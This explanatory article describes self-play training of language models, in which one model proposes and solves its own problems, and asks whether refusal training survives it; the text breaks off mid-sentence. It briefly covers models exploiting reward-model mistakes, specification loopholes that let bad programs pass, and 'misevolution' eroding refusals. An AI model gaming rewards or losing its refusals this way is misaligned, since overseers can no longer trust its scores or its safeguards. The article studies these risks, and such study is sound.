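# Self-play training of language models with proposer and solver roles, and whether safety alignment survives it

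## Training a language model on its own output, and what is meant by safety alignment

Proposer-solver self-play trains a large language model on problems that the model itself writes. The model first acts as proposer and writes a problem, then acts as solver and tries to answer it. A verifier decides whether the answer is right. The verifier may be a program that runs code, a proof checker, a majority vote among several answers, or another model acting as judge. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the verifier's decisions to update the model's weights, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. This is a form of self-training, which means updating a model on data or tasks that the model produced. Its main appeal is that people supply few or none of the problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes high-quality training data as increasingly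 scarce and costly.

Companies that release chat models usually train them to decline dangerous requests. Researchers disagree about whether models still do this after self-play. Some have found that models refuse less often after training on their own output. Others find that reinforcement learning with checkable answers leaves refusal rates roughly unchanged, and a third group uses self-play to train safe behaviour directly. Much of the disagreement arises because experiments start from different models and their safety tests count different things.

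### How a language model gets its training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and extends the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?"

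Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective on different text. Developers collect requests paired with good replies, often around a million pairs, and train the model to predict the replies. After this stage the model answers that the capital is Paris. Because the model learns by imitation, a person or a stronger model must write the replies first.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it samples itself rather than from example replies. Each reply is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. Lambert names safety as an early and popular use of RLHF. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised hard enough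 against it will start to exploit its mistakes.

When a program can check a model's answer, developers can replace the proxy reward model with a function that verifies the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known answer to a mathematics problem. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), otherwise keeps the RLHF objective. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name. Its RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts and improved grade-school mathematics while maintaining performance on other tasks. Lambert takes this as an example of how "surgically" reinforcement learning can change a model. If reinforcement learning is generally this precise, one would expect refusals to survive it too.

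RLVR still needs people to write the questions and record the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that need in *Absolute Zero* by having one model propose its own coding tasks.

### Turning rewards into changes of weight

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each question, so as to judge whether a given answer beat expectations. GRPO saves that expense. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of answer *i*, meaning how strongly the update pushes towards or away from it, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

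$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes RLVR as using a verifier instead, which gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 to any other.

For example, a model might answer the question 17 × 24 with a group of four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, including the reasoning steps, so sloppy reasoning that reaches 408 gets the same advantage as careful reasoning.

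If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. This is why designers give the proposer a learnability reward, which is highest for problems the solver gets right only some of the time.

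GRPO has two brakes. One is clipping: once an update has moved a token's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, pushing it further in the same direction earns nothing more. The other brake is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

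where *r* is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and β sets the price of moving away from that copy. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04.

The KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a reference model that refuses harmful requests, but this protects refusal less than it might seem to. The algorithm computes the penalty on the training prompts, which in self-play are mathematics or coding problems, so it does not directly penalize a changed reply to a request for a bomb recipe. The reference model may also change. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current model becomes the new reference at the start of each iteration, and Wang and colleagues likewise anchor each round of self-play to the model that began the round. Over ten rounds, a model can therefore move far from the original, because each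 round's penalty measures only the change made in that round. Some developers omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics, drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, usually with some safety training. The two kinds of model respond differently even to harmless input. Lambert prompts one of each with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

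Researchers can test whether self-play erodes refusal only if the starting model already refuses harmful requests. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it has little refusal to lose. If it complies with harmful requests after self-play, researchers have learned only that self-play did not create refusal, which few people expected it to do. Many self-play systems, however, start from base models. Zhao and colleagues describe a family of "zero" methods that apply RLVR directly to a base model without prior fine-tuning.

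The distinction between base models and safety-aligned models is probably blurring. The web now contains many chatbot replies, including polite refusals, so a base model can learn to refuse during pretraining. The sensible control is to run the same test on the model before and after self-play, whether it is labelled base or aligned.

### What earlier systems let the model produce

Learning from self-play is much older than language models. Its best-known success is AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes being trained on chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero began with random moves and the rules of the game. It played against itself, scored each finished game as −1, 0 or +1, and adjusted its network to predict the results and the moves its search had favoured. In chess it overtook Stockfish,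 a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero generated all its own experience but never had to judge who had won, because the rules determine that with perfect reliability. Most questions people ask a language model have no comparable rules for scoring the answer.

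Both players in a board game have the same goal. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gave the two sides different jobs, and is the direct precursor of the proposer and solver roles. One copy of an agent, Alice, moves about in a simulated environment and then stops. The other copy, Bob, has to repeat what she did or undo it. Bob's reward is −γ*t*_B, where *t*_B is the time he takes and γ is a scaling constant, so it is higher when he finishes sooner. Alice's reward is γ max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A), where *t*_A is her own time, so it is higher for tasks that are slow for Bob and quick for her.

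Suppose an episode may last 30 steps. If Alice spends 5 steps on a task and Bob fails at it, using up the other 25, she earns 20γ. If she had spent 12 steps on a task that Bob also failed, he would have had 18 left and she would have earned only 6γ. Her best policy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do, then move on to slightly harder ones once he masters those, which creates a curriculum automatically. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but held him back later, because she never set him a long journey.

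Alice sets a task by carrying it out, so the task is always possible. But a language model can easily write a problem that has no answer, or attach a wrong answer to a good problem, so self-play systems for language need some way of catching both errors.

Several systems had a language model generate one or two parts of its own training data and took the rest from people or another model.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Where the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on the result as though there had been no hint. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.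 Each round restarted from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting, so changes to the weights did not accumulate as they do when each round trains the latest version. Accuracy scores do not measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its chance of being right, which this style of training often damages, according to *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, eight tasks at a time and asked for new ones, discarded near-duplicates, and had the same model supply inputs and answers, which yielded about 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The pipeline did not check whether answers were correct,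 and in a sample of 200 instructions, 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with an acceptable answer. The model still learned to follow instructions, so noisy data is evidently good enough for teaching a format, though it is a less reliable basis for teaching mathematics.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SPIN. In each round, the current model acts as the opponent by answering prompts from a human-written dataset, and its successor trains to prefer the human answers to the opponent's. The successor then becomes the opponent for the next round. Over several rounds, the average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Because people supply both the tasks and the standard for answers, the process ends when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the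 human ones.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four answers to each prompt and grade them out of five. The model then trained to prefer the best answer to the worst. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. Over three iterations, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, and its grades agreed somewhat better with human rankings. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may account for part of the win rate, and the gains in mathematics were small. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later described existing methods of this kind as poor at mathematics, where answers are easiest to check independently. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, but they suggested that a model that improves as a judge might get safer with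 each round, as it learns to catch cases that earlier versions missed.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues had rewarded Alice for its choice of problem, but none of these language systems rewarded a model in this way. Absolute Zero brought that reward back and cites the Alice and Bob work as a precedent.

### What the safety tests count

In the experiments on self-play, safety alignment means a model's trained disposition to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions, as measured by tests. This is narrower than "alignment" in general, which can mean anything from good manners to having the right values. Researchers report safety alignment using several measures with similar names.

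The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The *safe rate* is the share of its responses to harmful requests that a judge, nearly always another model, rates harmless. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful response. *Over-refusal* is declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. It must be measured separately, because a model that declines everything gets perfect refusal and safe rates.

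A reply that neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it counts towards a model's safe rate but not its refusal rate. Suppose a tester asks how to steal a neighbour's car, and the model replies that modern cars have alarms and immobilisers and that theft varies by region. The model has not declined to answer, but a thief could not use the reply. A base model that answered with three more questions about cars would be scored the same way.

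A model can start refusing fewer harmful requests without any change in its safe rate, which counts both refusals and useless replies. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 60, gives useless replies to 15 and harmful ones to 25. Its refusal rate is 60% and its safe rate is 75%. If after further training it declines 40, gives useless replies to 35 and harmful ones to 25, its refusals have fallen by a third but its safe rate is still 75%. The safe rate can also fall when the model is no more willing to comply than before. This error is more worrying for self-play, because self-play is meant to make models better at tasks like coding. If a model was always willing to write malware but did it badly, its safe rate will fall as its coding improves.

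Five test sets recur in the evidence:

- **HarmBench** asks for help with harmful acts such as cybercrime, misinformation and making chemical or biological weapons. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced it as a standard way to compare attacks and defences. Some of its requests, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes, come wrapped in a realistic context, which makes models more likely to comply.
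- **SALAD-Bench** asks harmful questions from a large, finely divided catalogue of risks.
- **HEx-PHI** asks for things that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. It comes from the work which found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal.
- **AdvBench** gives short, blunt instructions to do something harmful, with no disguise.
- **RedCode-Gen** asks a model to write malicious code.

Safe rates can be scored differently even within one study. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that drifts into harmful behaviour, reports a safe rate on several of these sets. On HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, it uses each benchmark's own classifier to sort replies into safe and unsafe. On HEx-PHI, it has GPT-4.1 grade each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe) and counts only a 5 as unsafe, so a reply graded 4 counts as safe, just as a refusal does.

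## How one model sets and solves its own problems: Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero trains a language model on short Python programs that the model writes itself. Zhao and colleagues present it as a general scheme that could use any environment able to check answers. They build one version, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which uses a Python interpreter as the environment. The interpreter guards against the two errors that language models make when they write their own problems. Every problem has an answer because the program has to run and return something, and the recorded answer is right because Python, not the model, computes it.

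### One step of training

Each item of training data consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Before training begins, the model writes a starting set of these triplets. Its only example at first is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, but each new valid program can then serve as an example for the next. The model's weights do not change during this stage, which ends when the buffer (the store of past triplets) holds four batches' worth.

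1. The system draws six triplets at random from the buffer and shows them to the model as examples.
2. The model, as proposer, writes a new program and an input for it. The prompt asks for something unlike the examples that takes long, multi-step reasoning to work out, and describes the result as an I.Q. test.
3. Python runs the program on the input. If the program passes the validity checks, Python's output completes the triplet, which joins the buffer.
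4. The model, as solver, tries the new task eight times. Its success rate serves as an estimate of difficulty and determines the proposer's reward.
5. The solver answers a batch of valid tasks, and Python marks each answer right or wrong.
6. The algorithm updates the weights on both the proposals and the answers. Both roles share one set of weights, so the improved solver is also the next proposer.

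The system uses a program only if it passes the checks in step 3. The program must run without an error and return a value. It must also avoid a list of forbidden modules, such as those that start other processes. Zhao and colleagues call this a check of "program safety", but it protects the computer that runs the code and doesn't test whether the model would help someone cause harm. Finally, the program must be deterministic, meaning that it returns the same output every time, because otherwise a correct prediction might not match the recorded answer. The system tests this by running each program twice, which takes little computation but can miss some nondeterministic programs. A program whose output differs one time in a hundred would pass about 98% of the time.

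The gate admits every valid triplet, even those that give the proposer no reward because they are too easy or too hard. The proposer's reward therefore affects what the model proposes later but doesn't filter the current batch. If too few proposals pass the checks, the system fills the batch with older tasks from the buffer.

Without the examples in step 1, the average score fell by about 5 points in mathematics and about 1 in coding. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent examples over old ones, they saw signs of collapse. They also tried filling the initial buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, instead of problems the model had written itself. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower.

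### Three questions from one program

A triplet can become three different tasks, depending on which part the solver has to supply. Suppose the proposer writes this program, with the input [1, 2, 3]:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total += n * n
    return total
```

The function adds up the squares of the odd numbers, so Python returns 1 + 9 = 10.

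In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, which is 10 here. It has to work through the loop without running the code.

In *abduction*, the solver sees the program and the output, 10, and looks for an input that would produce it. The original input would work, but so would [3, 1] or [8, 1, 3], so Python runs the program on the solver's input and checks only whether the result is 10. Models tend to approach these tasks by trial and error, and their answers lengthen more over training than they do on the other two kinds of task.

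In *induction*, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes an existing program from the buffer and writes a set of new inputs for it. It also writes a short message as a hint, because infinitely many functions fit any small set of examples. Python computes the outputs. For the program above, the inputs might be [1, 2, 3], [4], [5], [2, 3, 3], [7, 1] and [6, 8], with the message "Some of the numbers don't count." The solver sees the message and the first three pairs, whose outputs are 10, 0 and 25. To be marked right, its program must also return 18, 50 and 0 for the three hidden inputs, so a program that only listed the visible answers would fail.

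All three tasks rely on problems being easier to set than to solve. Python can run a program forwards quickly, but working backwards from an output to an input may be very hard. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use this difference to explain how a model can learn from itself even though the proposer and solver share the same weights. Their extreme case is a one-way function, which is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. It also shows the limit of the idea, because the solver learns nothing from a problem so far beyond its ability that it looks like noise.

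Training on a mixture of tasks seems to help. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 overall when trained on all three kinds of task, 43.8 without induction and 43.3 with deduction alone.

### The two rewards

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the eight attempts in which the solver succeeded:

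$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives no reward for a task that the solver never gets right. It receives 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, 0.5 for four successes, and 0 for eight. The reward is therefore highest when the solver succeeds only once, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

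The two descriptions are closer than they look, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If the solver's true success rate on a task is one in eight, it will fail all eight attempts about 34% of the time, and the proposer will then get nothing. For a task with true success rate *p*, the proposer's expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

which is highest when *p* is about 0.26. On average, then, the best tasks to propose are those that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

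Other researchers have put the peak elsewhere. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, reran Absolute Zero with a reward of 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. *ANCORA* (2026), another self-play system, has a smooth version, 4*s*(1 − *s*), with the same peak. Its main run instead pays the proposer only when the solver succeeds exactly once, on the grounds that this single success is rare and informative. With eight attempts, the rewards compare like this:

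| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Chae and colleagues | *ANCORA*, smooth | *ANCORA*, main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the peak to one half did not help Absolute Zero. Chae and colleagues found that it lowered the final validation accuracy by 2%.

Both roles are also penalized for formatting errors. The model has to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted one, and −1 for a response with formatting errors. The proposer's response counts as well formatted only if it yields a valid task, so a program that crashes gets −1, just as missing tags do.

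The full objective adds the two rewards together:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,(x,y^\star)}\big[\,r_{\text{propose}}(\tau,\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r_{\text{solve}}(y,y^\star)\right]\big]\Big]$$

Here *z* is the set of examples from the buffer, τ is the proposal the model writes after seeing them, and *x* and *y*\* are the question and correct answer that Python produces from the proposal. The solver's answer is *y*, and λ sets the weight of solving relative to proposing. The model π_θ uses the same weights, θ, in both terms. The two roles partly conflict, since a harder task raises the proposer's reward and lowers the solver's, but the proposer gets no reward for an impossible task.

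The proposer's reward in this objective is supposed to measure how much the model would improve by training on the task, and the success rate is a substitute that takes less compute. A system can measure improvement directly by training a copy of the solver on some proposed problems and checking whether it gets better. *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplements a system that does this. Training it for 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and produced a worse model than 200 steps with Absolute Zero's reward, which took about 71 GPU-hours.

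The substitute loses information, because two equally difficult tasks can exercise different skills. *CompassPlay* uses a different proxy, rewarding the proposer when training on its task would push the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as training on 32 reference mathematics problems. Averaged over three runs, this beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, though the mathematics gap is about as large as the spread between runs. The reference problems come from an existing dataset with worked answers, so this version relies on outside data, unlike Absolute Zero.

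### Six baselines and no KL penalty

GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers to the same question. Apart from the eight answers used to estimate difficulty, Absolute Zero samples only one answer per question for training, so it needs a different baseline. An existing algorithm, REINFORCE++, uses the average reward of the whole batch. But Absolute Zero's batch mixes two roles and three kinds of task, whose rewards aren't directly comparable. A proposal that earns 0.5 may be one of the better proposals, yet it would look mediocre next to a routine correct answer, which earns 1.

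Zhao and colleagues therefore compute six separate averages, one for each combination of role and task type, and call the method Task-Relative REINFORCE++, or TRR++. The formula for the advantage is the same as GRPO's, except that the mean and standard deviation come from all the responses in the batch with the same role and task type. The algorithm compares a deduction answer only with other deduction answers, and an abduction proposal only with other abduction proposals.

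This slightly changes the reason for giving the proposer no reward for trivial tasks. Under GRPO, a question that the solver always gets right produces no update. Under TRR++, it still produces an update, because the reward for a correct answer is above the average for its task type. But that update only reinforces something the model already does reliably, so it uses up training without teaching much.

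Absolute Zero trains without a KL penalty. Its hyperparameter table lists the penalty as "False" for both the loss and the reward. Clipping limits each update, but a run has 500 steps, and nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting model had learned to refuse harmful requests, neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward would measure whether it still refused them. The original experiments cannot show whether training erodes refusals, because they start from base models.

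### Scores in coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested coding on three programming benchmarks and mathematics on six sets of problems, mostly from competitions. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages. These results are from 2025, on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which were small even then. The absolute scores are now far below those of leading models.

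| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

Among the Qwen coding models, larger ones gained more. Most of the improvement came in mathematics, even though every training task was about Python. Models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The 7B coding model started behind the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics, at 23.9 against 27.5, but finished training slightly ahead, at 39.1 against 38.4. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that coding skill strengthens reasoning in general.

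The 7B coding model scored 50.4 overall, beating the best earlier model of its size in the comparison, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-curated examples. That is a strong result for a system given no outside problems, but the average somewhat overstates it, because the model led by doing fairly well in both coding and mathematics. Several models trained on human-written mathematics did better in that subject, with averages of up to 45.8. Self-play brought the ordinary 7B base model to 46.8 overall, about the same on these tests as Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model, which scored 46.7 after training on over a million examples. Some of the gain from self-play may therefore be what any competent training would produce.

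The mathematics average is also noisy. Two of its six test sets are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which have only 30 questions each but count as much as a set of 500. One more correct answer raises that year's score by 3.3 points, so the 14B coding model's rise from 0 to 23.3 on the 2024 edition amounts to seven questions.

A later replication found a smaller transfer to mathematics. *CompassPlay* reports three runs of Absolute Zero's method from the same 7B coding model. Average coding accuracy rose from 46.6 to 56.9 and mathematics from 40.5 to 47.7, on a somewhat different selection of tests. Four of the mathematics tests appear in both studies (the replication's final Minerva score follows from its average over five tests):

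| Test | Zhao and colleagues | *CompassPlay* |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |
| Minerva | 17.3 → 36.4 | 18.0 → about 26.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |

The replication stopped at 200 steps, which may explain much of the difference. Still, the transfer seems real but less reliable than it looked from the original scores.

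The results for Llama fit this pattern. It gained 3.2 points from self-play, while the same base model gained 4.5 points from reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems. Self-play builds on what the base model can already do, so a weak model is less able to teach itself. The Llama model also produced the disturbing reasoning that Zhao and colleagues called the "uh-oh moment".

### How much the trained proposer contributes

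Absolute Zero differs from earlier language systems in rewarding the model for its choice of problem, but this reward adds surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the 7B base model scored 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full method. They concluded that training the proposer helps but may not be the most critical part. In *CompassPlay*, a single solver-only run scored 55.0 in coding, compared with an average of 56.9 for the full method, and 48.0 in mathematics, compared with 47.7.

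*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports that freezing the proposer made the solver stop improving early, because the questions no longer became harder or more varied. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, even an unrewarded proposer changes whenever the solver learns, because the two roles share weights. The comparison suggests that the proposer has to keep changing, and that rewarding it separately matters less.

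With the reward in place, the tasks get harder as training progresses. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different stages of a 7B model's training and had the original and trained models attempt each one eight times. Success rates were lower on questions from later in training.

Attempts to improve the proposer by other means mostly failed. Zhao and colleagues tried extra rewards for complicated programs and for programs unlike the examples, with no significant effect. They also asked the model to build new programs out of old ones, hoping the tasks would become progressively harder, but it often just called the old program and returned the result unchanged. They expected that removing comments from the proposed programs would make the tasks usefully harder, but it caused a large drop in performance. One explanation they offer is that the comments contain hints from the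 proposer, and the solver cannot do some of the tasks without them.

### Whether the training adds new ability

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99%. Training that raises the success rate to 60% also raises pass@1 to 60%, but hardly changes pass@100. A model that had learned to solve new problems should still outscore the original when both get many attempts.

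Chae and colleagues ran this test on the 3B and 7B coding models before and after Absolute Zero training. The trained models scored higher than the base models when *k* was small but lower when *k* was large. The deficit at large *k* was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that self-play destroyed abilities, but there was no sign of new ones either. These results suggest that the training mainly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

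Chae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning of this kind adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model itself samples. They write the update as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

where *w* is a weight that is larger for better-rewarded answers and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model gives an answer a probability of zero, multiplying by *w* leaves it at zero. The model will never sample that answer, so it can never earn a reward for it.

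The argument is less restrictive than it sounds. Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so Chae and colleagues add a version for very unlikely answers, in which each update can multiply their total probability by at most a constant. But even a limit of 1.05 per step would let that probability grow by a factor of tens of billions over 500 steps. The formula also treats each question separately, whereas training a neural network on one question changes its answers to others. The gains in mathematics are an example, since the model never trained on the mathematics tests or anything much like them. The pass@*k* results are better evidence than the theorem, though they cover only two small models.

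Whether the training creates abilities or only sharpens existing ones makes little difference for safety. A model that refuses a harmful request can often produce the harmful answer, but gives it a low probability. Training that only shifts probabilities among existing responses could make that answer common.

One way past the limit is to train on answers that the model did not sample. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B write Lua programs and predict what they would print. If the model got a program wrong in at least one of four attempts, Schröder added the program to a growing training set, with the interpreter's actual output as the answer. Supervised training on this set taught the model the correct outputs, even for programs it had never predicted correctly. Absolute Zero cannot learn from programs the model always gets wrong, because it has to sample a correct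 answer before it can reinforce one.

Over three rounds, accuracy on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. For comparison, Schröder trained the base model once on the same number of programs, all written by the base model, and it reached 14.6%. The 2.1-point difference between the two results was statistically inconclusive. The checked answers clearly helped, but whether having each round's model write the next round's problems made a difference is uncertain. The same procedure produced no gain on tasks from software repositories.

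Chae and colleagues also compared the weights before and after training. In the 7B coding model, about 46% of the weights did not change at all, a smaller share than in comparable models trained with RLVR on existing problems but a larger share than in models that went through supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it ignores how far each weight moved and the models came from different groups with different training settings. Chae and colleagues leave open whether changing more of the weights makes a model more likely to forget what it learned earlier, which for an instruction-tuned model would include when to refuse.

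## Other systems, and how each checks the answers

Absolute Zero can only set problems that a Python interpreter can answer. To practise history questions, word problems or essay writing, a model needs another source of correct answers. That source determines which tasks the model can practise and which of its mistakes the training will reinforce.

A *grounded reward* scores an answer by comparing it with one established outside the model, for instance by running code or reading a document. A *self-consistency reward* scores an answer by whether it agrees with the model's other answers. This method can be used for more tasks because it doesn't need a code interpreter or a collection of documents. But if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, a self-consistency reward will train it to make that mistake every time.

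### Proofs about programs

Absolute Zero's induction tasks test a program on only a few inputs, which doesn't prove that it is correct. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces such tests with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as required on every permitted input. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with any extra statements the proof needs. A tool called Verus then tries to prove that the program meets the specification.

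Verus never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't find the proof. GRPO would push the solver away from those correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on only the accepted programs, restarting from the original model each round, as STaR did.

The proposer's prompt changes as the solver improves, but its weights stay fixed. Each prompt contains 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how many of the solver's ten attempts passed, and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level. This controls difficulty only loosely. The solver passed 55% of the time on problems meant to be easy and 36% on problems meant to be hard.

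The solver was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and the loop began with 274 specifications translated from human-written problems. On a separate set of 78 verified programming tasks, the trained model succeeded on 25.3% of first attempts, compared with 11.0% for the same training without any new problems. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every program the solver wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it, the score fell to 11.3%, only 0.3 percentage points above training without new problems. The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from a different setting, in which the model practises on the test specifications themselves.

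Verus cannot check whether a specification describes a sensible task. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The proposer in this system earns no reward, so training doesn't encourage it to write specifications with such loopholes, but it may still do so by accident.

### Documents and search

Few questions outside programming have a formal specification, but many have answers in a document. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer drawn from the passage. The question may be multiple choice or have a short answer such as a number. The solver has to answer without the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver may lack, even though both roles share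 the same weights.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to work out that the moon and star must look the same size in the sky, then set up the proportion.

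The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results over eight attempts, counting each as 1 or 0:

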